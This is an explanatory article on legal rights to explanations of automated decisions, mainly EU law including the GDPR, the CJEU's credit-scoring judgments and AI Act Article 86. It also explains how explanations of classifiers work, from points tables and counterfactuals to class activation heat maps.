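# Explaining automated decisions: what the law demands, how explanations of classifiers work, and the link to predictable behaviour

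## What does it mean for an AI system to explain a decision?

Banks, insurers, employers and public authorities use software to decide, for example, who gets a loan or a job interview. An automated decision is a decision about a person made by technical means, without meaningful human involvement. Laws in Europe, the United States and elsewhere give the affected person, to varying degrees, a right to learn how the decision was made, which lawyers call a right to explanation. Computer scientists working in a field called explainable AI produce accounts of why a system gave a particular output.

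Lawyers and computer scientists use the same terms with somewhat different meanings. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argue in *Get Your Act Together* that explainable AI treats transparency as a formal property of an algorithm, whereas the law treats it as a means to other ends, often working out who is to blame when an outcome turns out to be wrong. One small example can clarify most of the terms.

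### One loan refusal

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year. Its software is a classifier, a model that takes an input (here, her data) and gives each possible category a score. The categories are "will repay" and "will default". In the simplest version the model is a points table: 2 points for every £1,000 of income, 3 points for every year with the current employer, and 15 points off for each payment missed in the past two years. She has been in her job for five years and has missed one payment, so she gets 60 + 15 − 15 = 60 points. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns her points *s* into a probability of repayment *p*:

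p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 50) / 20))

For 60 points this gives about 0.62. The score for default is the remaining 0.38.

According to the classifier's scores, she is more likely to repay than not, but the bank refuses the loan because she falls below a threshold that it sets separately, in this case 90 points, or a repayment probability of about 0.88. Such a high threshold can make business sense. If a repaid loan earns the bank an amount *g* and a default costs it *L*, lending is profitable on average only when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, so *p* must exceed *L* / (*L* + *g*). A threshold of 0.88 suits a bank that loses a little over seven times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Part of the reason for the refusal is therefore a financial judgement made outside the model, which studying the scoring would not reveal.

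The bank could replace the table with a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. To train the network, engineers run past loans through it, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every parameter in whichever direction reduces the error, so no person picks the values. The network may sort good borrowers from bad ones better than the table did, but it can have millions of parameters where the table had three weights, and usually no single parameter represents income or missed payments.

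Older AI systems had less of this problem. As Gyevnar and colleagues point out, the expert systems that first made AI a commercial product worked from explicit symbols and rules, so a person could follow their reasoning. The makers of a trained network can read every parameter without learning how it reaches its decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe the inside of a modern model as millions of interdependent variables. They consider it extremely hard to convey that state to a layperson in a way that helps them reason about what the model does.

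Such a model is usually called a black box: people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the path from one to the other. The term is also used more loosely. ISO/IEC (2025), the joint programme of two international standards bodies, distinguishes a "closed box", which gives outsiders only outputs, from an "opaque box", whose decision process is not in an intelligible form. A secret points table is closed to the applicant, even though it is easy to follow. The bank's network is opaque even to the engineers who own it. An organisation's undisclosed practices, such as the bank's threshold, can also create opacity. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an unaltered edition of a 2020 ISO/IEC report, notes that such practices around a system can make even an interpretable model opaque to outsiders.

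### What the applicant might be asking

The woman who asks the bank "why?" could be after several different things.

She may want to know how the system works in general. A global explanation answers this by describing the model as a whole. The points table already serves as its own global explanation. For the network, the explanation might be a list of the factors that weigh most across all applicants.

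More probably she wants to know why her own application failed. That calls for a local explanation, an account of why one particular input got its output. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it is said to have contributed. Hers would be +60 for income, +15 for years in the job and −15 for the missed payment. Even in this transparent case, an attribution needs a stated point of comparison before it means much. Income brought her the most points, but it is also the reason the bank would most likely give for her falling short, because her income counts against her only in comparison with somebody who earns more. For a model that classifies images, the equivalent is a heat map, which marks the regions of the image that a method picks out as having mattered.

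Or she may want to know what would have changed the outcome. Wachter and colleagues built their proposal on this question, and an answer to it is called a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The imaginary points table gives the same answer, since £45,000 brings 90 points for income, and 90 + 15 − 15 meets the threshold exactly. She would also reach 90 points on her present salary with no missed payment and five more years in her job. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several such alternatives, because the person may not be able to make the smallest numerical change.

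Their approach is attractive because a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without having to explain the system's internal logic. However, their definition explicitly assumes that all other variables stay constant, and in practice they often change. If the woman gets her £45,000 by moving to a new employer, her five years of service drop to zero, her total comes to 75, and the bank refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested calculating a change of income together with the change of career that would produce it.

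Finally, she may be asking whether the decision was justified, which none of the other answers settles. If the table took off 20 points for living in a certain district, the bank could explain her refusal completely and still have treated her unlawfully. The aims that Wachter and colleagues set for an explanation include helping the person understand a decision, giving her grounds to contest it, and showing her how to get a better one. An explanation of the district rule would give her those grounds by showing that the decision was a bad one.

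### Readable models and explanations after the fact

There are two broad ways to get such answers. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an influential 2016 essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, puts this under the question "how does the model work?" *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) gives a practical test, which is that a person should reasonably be able to inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output for a given input. The points table passes this test, and so does a short decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with thousands of branches would fail, even though each branch is readable on its own, so the study limits the depth of its trees.

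The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, computed after the fact for a model that was not built to be readable. Lipton treats such explanations as further information that can be drawn from the model. Most of the well-known techniques, including heat maps, are post-hoc. These methods also work on readable models and are sometimes useful there, because a model that a statistician can interpret may still need explaining to a borrower. Gyevnar and colleagues remark that the bare weights of even a simple statistical formula will likely mean nothing to a layperson.

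Post-hoc methods can be applied to more models, but their explanations may be less faithful, meaning less accurate about what drove the model's output. A reason for refusal read straight off the points table is part of the calculation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is produced separately and can be wrong. The telecoms company Orange compares this to a nightclub bouncer who tells people they are not dressed right to hide his real reason for turning them away. According to Orange, the researchers Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan have demonstrated the software equivalent. A dishonest operator builds a second model that reaches the same output as the first for respectable reasons, then presents those reasons even though they did not drive the original decision.

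In its 2025 specification, ISO/IEC distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a "justification", which identifies causes sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected it. Either counts as an explanation if it is put in terms people can understand, so the bouncer's dress code could qualify. The specification also allows an explanation for an end user to be easy to understand at the expense of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is defensible when the user wants to know how to get a loan next year, but it is a poor choice if they suspect discrimination.

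### Explainability and predictability

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* reproduces the definition of explainability from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology: the property that a system can express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that the aim is to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the course of action was optimal. The 2025 specification from ISO/IEC puts more emphasis on the audience. It says explainability enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour, so the same network could be explainable to an auditor but not to a borrower.

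ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines predictability as the property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". It adapts the phrase from an earlier text about personal data, where the assumptions concerned what a system does with people's information. The standard uses "prediction" for the primary output of an AI system, such as the repayment score, whereas predictability concerns people's ability to form reliable expectations of the system before it produces anything.

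"Reliable assumptions about the output" can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI regulation often slide between them.

*Single-case predictability* means that someone can say in advance what output a given input will produce. The points table is fully predictable in this sense, because the applicant can add up her own points. Researchers measure a similar property called simulatability, which is how well a person or another model, given an explanation, can predict the explained model's output on new inputs. The Bureau of Indian Standards text uses predictability in this sense, describing it as the human capacity to infer a system's next actions in a given environment.

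*Error-rate predictability* means that people know how often the system goes wrong under known conditions. The bank can test its network on past loans that it kept out of training and find, say, that 8 in 100 borrowers above the threshold default. As long as new applicants resemble the old ones, the bank can use that figure to plan without knowing which borrowers will default.

*Bounded predictability* means that behaviour stays within known limits even under new conditions. A bank that programs a £20,000 ceiling into its software knows that no automated loan will exceed that amount, whatever the network computes and whoever applies. However, the bank cannot use the ceiling to predict the next applicant's result.

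A system can have one of these without the others. In a recession, the applicant can still work out her exact points, but the bank no longer knows what share of people with 90 points will repay. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the difference between average performance and individual cases with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same overall performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on the fog, and a simple curve fitted to those conditions predicts most of them. For two of the six, the failures follow a complicated pattern, or perhaps none. A passenger can know when to stay at home only with the systems whose failures are predictable.

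The paper focuses mainly on predicting whether a system will succeed or stay safe, and much less on predicting its exact output. Success and safety are often the more sensible things to predict. Someone who asks a language model for an original marketing speech does not want to know the words beforehand, only that the speech will follow the outline and offend nobody. The paper also treats anticipating failures as more important than explaining them afterwards. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, for example, the key question in the paper is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure.

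### From reasons to foresight

Laws required reasons for decisions before today's hard-to-explain models existed. France's data protection law of January 1978 let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them, and barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on an automated profile. In the United States, Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and amended it in 1976 to let rejected applicants obtain the specific reasons, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 data protection directive took up the French idea by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of matters such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),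 adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018, replaced the directive. Scholars soon disagreed over whether its articles on automated decisions amount to a right to explanation.

These laws grew out of concern for people who want to understand or contest a decision made about them. AI regulators have since added the concern that nobody can predict the behaviour of a system that nobody can explain. But according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, people trust a technology when they can infer what it will do in a particular situation, "even if one cannot explain why it is doing it". It is therefore an open question whether being able to explain a system is the same as being able to predict its behaviour. The answer may depend on whether prediction means knowing the outcome of a single case, knowing the error rate, or trusting that the system will stay within certain bounds.

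## What does a right to explanation require of a system?

In the European Union, the right to explanation comes from a few provisions of the GDPR, though the phrase does not appear in the binding ones. Scholars argued for years over whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled the question in February 2025 in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

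### The provisions

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

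Articles 13 and 14 oblige the controller to volunteer information. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Article 15 lets the person ask for the information, including after the decision. If automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 take place, all three articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences for them.

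The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71. Recitals introduce an EU law and set out its purposes. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but a recital does not create a duty by itself. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and says that such decisions should come with safeguards, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22 repeats most of these safeguards but omits the right to an explanation.

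### Nine years of disagreement

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They held that the new regulation would in effect let people ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about them. They thought an adequate answer would at least have to relate the inputs to the prediction, for example by showing whether the model was less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants.

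Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They argued that people had a right to be informed about how a system works in general (a global explanation), but no right to an explanation of a particular decision (a local one). On their reading, Articles 13 and 14 take effect when the controller obtains the data, usually before any decision exists, so they can only require general information. Article 15 uses the same words and should therefore mean the same thing. Recital 71 was not binding, and the legislators had considered requiring an explanation in the articles but had not done so.

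Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision, and that a general description often will not be enough for that. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated so neatly. The points table from the loan example supports them. Anyone who knows the whole table and the applicant's data can work out why she got 60 points, so a complete enough explanation of the system also explains her case. It is much harder to get from one to the other with a neural network, but that difficulty comes from the technology and is little evidence of what the legislators meant.

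### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns a woman identified in the judgment only as CK. A mobile operator refused to give her a contract, or to extend one, because an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but the court did not think this showed her how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing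 more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court noticed something odd. The information CK had received showed her to have very good credit, while the assessment that cost her the contract had rated her as not creditworthy. Either the agency had explained a different calculation from the one it had used, or it had left something out. The court appointed an expert to say what CK would need, and the expert listed five things:

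- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value
- the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers

The intervals matter because scoring tables often work in bands. If everyone earning between £30,000 and £35,000 gets the same points, an applicant on £30,000 gains nothing from a rise of £3,000, and she cannot know this without seeing where the bands begin. The other people's scores were meant to let CK check whether the agency was telling the truth. The Vienna court thought that only the full list would allow such a check, and that without one a controller could give out false information and the right would be worthless. It asked the CJEU whether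 the GDPR requires that much disclosure.

### What the CJEU required

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The right therefore covers both general and particular explanations, contrary to the main argument of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. The court reasoned much as Selbst and Powles did. The information is mainly meant to help people use their Article 22 rights to express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. Recital 71 confirmed this reading. The judges also compared translations of "meaningful", which lean towards "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Spanish, and treated these senses as applying together.

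The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. This entitles the person to what ISO/IEC calls the rationale, not merely a justification, so the controller can't do what the nightclub bouncer did. The requirement also covers CK's contradictory score. If the agency had run one calculation and described another, it had to explain how it reached the real result and the difference between the two.

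The judges ruled that a controller does not comply by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The logistic function in the loan example is completely accurate, but most applicants could not use it. The judges also ruled that a system's complexity does not release the controller from the duty to explain. The judgment therefore permits black boxes, but a firm that cannot explain how its model treated a customer is in breach, however well the model performs.

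The more modest positive requirement is that the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, adds "and how they have been used". For credit profiles, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, welcomes the method and cites their paper. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), another commentary, presents it as a required part of every explanation. This goes further than the judgment, which treats it as one way of complying that a national court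 may accept.

A counterfactual alone can also leave out the most important information. If the points table penalised people from a certain district, the bank could truthfully tell one of them how much more income she needed without mentioning the district. That explanation would be short, clear and useful if she wanted a loan next year, but it would hide the ground on which she might have sued. Only the separate requirement to identify the data used would make the bank disclose that it had counted her district.

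### Secrets and verification

The judges did not adopt the expert's list, though they did not forbid courts to order such items. They dealt with the problem of checking differently. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU found that law incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case, so a national legislature cannot fix the result in advance.

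This procedure lets someone check the explanation, although it may not be the person affected. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls the judgment a first step because consumers still have no direct right to the weights. The protection also depends on an authority with the time and skill to test a scoring model. CK had by then spent more than five years trying to enforce a ruling she had already won.

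### When the score is the decision

CK's case rested on an earlier one, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A loan applicant in Germany had asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated a score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that it made no decisions because it only supplied information to lenders. The lender could not explain the score because it had never seen the calculation. In most lending, one company calculates the score and another refuses the customer, so each can say the other is responsible.

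The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in starting, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The agency must then provide the explanation, even if a bank clerk formally signs the refusal, as long as the score effectively determines what the clerk will do. But this depends on how heavily each client relies on the score in practice, which the agency may not know.

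### What the Austrian courts did next

The trade news site PPC Land reported that the Austrian Federal Administrative Court applied the new rules to a credit agency on 28 May 2025. The case resembles CK's, but the complainant appears to be someone else. The data protection authority had ruled in CK's favour before the litigation began, and her Federal Administrative Court judgment dates from 2019. In the 2025 case, the authority never decided on a complaint from December 2018 and had to pass the case to the court in 2020.

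The agency had denied making automated decisions and had suggested that it held no specific scores for the complainant. During the proceedings it emerged that it had sent scores to other companies in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good creditworthiness. It also claimed trade secrecy without saying which information was secret, and it did not submit the material for review, although the court repeatedly asked. The court gave it four weeks to explain its scoring and to state which data it used for which purpose.

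A later PPC Land report describes two similar decisions. The Austrian authority ruled in September 2025 that the agency KSV1870 had unlawfully used fully automated scoring that led to a consumer being denied energy services, and a court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%.

On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court limited what people can demand under the general right of access to their own data. A man had asked a credit bureau for the statistical values it fed into his score, arguing that they were his personal data because the bureau had selected them by his age and place of residence. The lower court agreed with him, but the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that he could not demand the values under this right. It accepted that the finished score is personal data, but held that general economic statistics, which may be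 identical for many people, do not become one person's data just because a firm uses them to calculate something about him.

The court expressly left open whether the bureau must reveal such values as part of the logic involved, a question that was the subject of parallel proceedings. The answer matters in practice because an explanation that lists only what the bureau knows about the individual could omit the main reason for a low score, such as frequent defaults among borrowers of the same age in the same area.

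### Enforcement and the next revision

Failures of this kind can be expensive. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board announced the Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some when the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. The fine covers both the automated decisions and the missing information,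 so it does not show how large a fine for a poor explanation alone would be.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would recast the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of the conditions under which controllers may take them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. These changes would make automation easier to justify while keeping the safeguards for the affected person. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that controllers could also refuse, or charge for, access requests that they judge abusive. That would affect explanations too, because people obtain them through access requests.

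None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. Their position differs from the Commission's on some points, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and warns that every line can change until the institutions agree.

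### Decisions that people and machines share

The GDPR right applies only when a decision is solely automated or almost entirely determined by a score. Many decisions are less clear-cut, as when a loan officer looks at the score, reads the file and then refuses the loan. Two newer EU laws cover these cases.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies when an organisation using an AI system (a "deployer") makes a decision based on the system's output. The system's use must be listed as high-risk in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article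 86*, the deployer must then give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that legislators deliberately made Article 86 wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. On a common reading, Article 22 did not apply if a human really examined each case, even if that human tended to follow the system's output. The *SCHUFA* judgment has since removed much of the need for a second right. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must still add something, and that it covers any use of a system that is apt to influence the outcome substantially. A recital refers more narrowly to decisions based predominantly on the output, so the boundary remains uncertain.

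Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that the GDPR takes precedence where it applies, but that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful information" should carry over to the AI Act. BEUC also wants the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that the person can complain to the authorities. The wording of Article 86 only partly supports this, because it requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which would not normally include the results of a bias test.

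Article 18 of Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers loans. It has the lowest threshold of the three, because it applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application has to tell the consumer without delay and mention any automated processing.

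| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The controller, including a credit agency whose score others rely on heavily | The organisation using the AI system | The lender |
| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with legal or similar effects, and a request | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, and a request | A credit assessment that involves automated processing, and a request |
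| What it must cover | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effect of the automated part |

Suppose a bank in the EU calculates its own scores with a neural network, and a loan officer with real authority to overrule the network refuses an applicant after reading her file. The GDPR right probably does not apply, but the directive does, and Article 86 may, depending on how much the score influenced the officer. If the bank instead used a points table written by its staff, the directive would still apply, but Article 86 very likely would not, because the AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people have written.

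### Has Article 86 started?

As the law is worded, the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to begin that day, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them shortly beforehand. For the uses listed in Annex III, it moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. It does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Many summaries leave out this distinction and say simply that the high-risk rules now start in December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) had given the same date for Article 86 before the amendment.

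It is less certain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article refers to high-risk systems, but the European Union has postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027, though an applicant could answer that Article 86 points to the list in Annex III, which already exists. An exemption for older systems may be a longer-lasting problem. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed parts of Chapter III apply, the Act covers its operator only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps an older scoring model unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. The GDPR and the credit directive have no exemption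 for old systems, and for the next few years they are the safer basis for a claim.

### What a firm has to build

None of these laws includes a technical specification. But a firm that wants to be able to answer someone like CK has to create most of the things it needs by the time it makes the decision, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

The firm needs a record of the inputs exactly as the model received them. A customer database is not enough, because the firm overwrites addresses and incomes when they change. The record should include values that the firm derived or looked up, such as a regional default rate, whether or not the person has a right to see them. The firm may need these records for years, since scores from 2016 were still at issue in the Austrian cases in 2025. But the GDPR also prohibits controllers from keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the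 firm has to choose a retention period it can defend.

Stored inputs are of little use without the model that processed them. Firms retrain models regularly, and an explanation computed from this year's version may be wrong about a refusal from two years ago. To describe what it actually applied, the firm has to archive each version of the model together with the code that prepares the data and any thresholds or rules applied to the score. The firm can test the archive by running the stored inputs through the archived version, which should reproduce the original score. In CK's case, this test would have shown whether the very good rating and the refusal came from the same calculation.

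The firm also needs a record of how it used each piece of data. Some data may only confirm an applicant's identity, some may enter the score, and some may trigger a fixed rule such as a minimum age. A points table shows directly how each item affected the score, while a neural network requires a post-hoc explanation. If a human reviewed the case, the firm should record what that person saw and whether they had the power to decide differently, since this determines which of the three laws applies.

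To follow the CJEU's suggestion, the firm must be able to change an input and run the model again. For the woman with 60 points, it would raise her income in steps until the total reached 90, then report the income needed, £45,000. This answer is a prediction of what the system would have done with a different application, so on this point the law requires a limited form of the single-case predictability described earlier. The law does not require the firm to tell her how often the model is wrong or how it would behave in a recession.

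The firm then has to turn the results into a few sentences that she can understand. It could write, "We used your income, your time in your current job and your payment record. Your income was too low for this loan given one missed payment. With the same record and an income of £45,000, we would have approved it." The firm can write a template in advance, but somebody should check that the sentences match the calculation in each type of case. The firm should also keep a full technical file, with the weights and test results, ready for an authority or court if it wants to claim trade secrecy.

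Explanations are harder to provide when several firms contribute to a decision. Suppose a credit agency produces the 60 points and the bank sets the threshold of 90. The agency can work out that £15,000 more income would add 30 points but doesn't know that 90 is enough, and the bank knows the threshold but can't see the weights, so neither can give the counterfactual alone. A third company may have built the model and hold the only archived copy. *SCHUFA* makes the agency answerable to the customer, and the credit directive makes the lender answerable, but neither provides for the exchange of data that a complete answer needs. The firms have to arrange that exchange in their contracts, including who keeps which records, for how long, and how quickly each must respond.

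### Rules outside the EU

Other countries and states have chosen different triggers and generally require less detail. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These generally allow significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. CJEU judgments issued since Brexit do not bind British courts, so a British applicant cannot simply rely on CK's case.

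In the United States, federal law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and some states are adding rules for other decisions. California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026, and then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions. Australia has taken the lightest approach, requiring only general disclosure.

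| | What triggers the duty | What the person can learn or do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to put their view, human intervention, a way to contest it | 2026 |
| California | A significant decision, for example on lending, housing, jobs or health care, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Notice beforehand and, on request, the purpose, the logic and the outcome for that person; in many cases an opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
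| Colorado | An adverse decision that automated technology materially influenced | A plain-language account of the decision and the technology's role, correction of wrong data, human review | 1 January 2027 |
| Australia | A computer program that uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions with significant effects | A statement in the organisation's privacy policy of the kinds of information and decisions involved | 10 December 2026 |

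An organisation could meet the Australian duty without storing any inputs, because it never has to explain an individual case. California comes closest to the EU, since its rules tie the explanation of the logic to the output for the particular person. However, businesses there may withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court.

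## How does a heat map explain an image classifier's output?

Explanations of image classifiers usually take the form of a heat map laid over the picture. Red typically marks the regions that mattered most for a chosen category, and blue those that mattered least. A list of how much each number in the image contributed would be little help, because a single pixel, unlike an applicant's income, means almost nothing on its own, and even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers.

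Grad-CAM, the best-known technique for making heat maps, dates from 2016. It uses the information that convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, retain about where things are in an image.

### What a convolutional network keeps in its last layers

A convolutional network works with filters, which are small grids of numbers, for example 7 by 7. Training sets these numbers, which determine the pattern each filter detects. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the filter number on top of it and adds up the products. The total is high when the patch contains the filter's pattern, such as a horizontal edge. The network repeats this across the whole image, and the totals form a grid called a feature map, which records where the pattern occurs and how strongly. The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of feature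 maps from the previous layer, so it can detect combinations of simpler patterns.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) traced strong responses in a network back to the pixels that produced them, to find out which patterns each layer responded to. The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and the third to textures such as mesh. Some feature maps in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs. The fifth, the last convolutional layer, responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varying positions. One map in that layer responded to grass in the background of photographs whose main subjects had little in common.

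The grids shrink through the network. The first layer of this network turned a 224 by 224 image into 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells, and the last convolutional layer passed on 256 maps of only 6 by 6. But the cells keep their arrangement, so a high number in the top left cell still means that the pattern occurs near the top left of the image. The position is only approximate, because each cell draws on a patch of the image much larger than the square it stands for.

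In many networks the feature maps then go into fully connected layers, where every unit receives every cell of every map and the spatial layout is lost. The last convolutional layer is therefore a good place to look for an explanation. Its patterns are complex enough to correspond to objects or parts of objects, and they still have positions in the image.

### Class activation mapping

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) made use of this by simplifying everything after the last convolutional layer. They replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to the average of its cells. The score for a category is then a weighted sum of these averages, so the end of the network resembles the bank's points table, with feature maps in place of income and years of service.

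The heat map follows from rearranging the sum. Call the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, and the category's weights for them w₁, w₂ and so on. Using the total of each map instead of its average, which only changes the scale, the score is:

S = w₁ × (total of A₁) + w₂ × (total of A₂) + …

The same result comes from weighting and adding the maps cell by cell first, and totalling the cells afterwards. The intermediate grid is the class activation map:

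M(i, j) = w₁ × A₁(i, j) + w₂ × A₂(i, j) + …

The cells of M add up to S, so the value in each cell is exactly what its position contributed to the score. As with the points table, the explanation is part of the calculation. However, it covers only the last step and does not explain how the network produced the feature maps.

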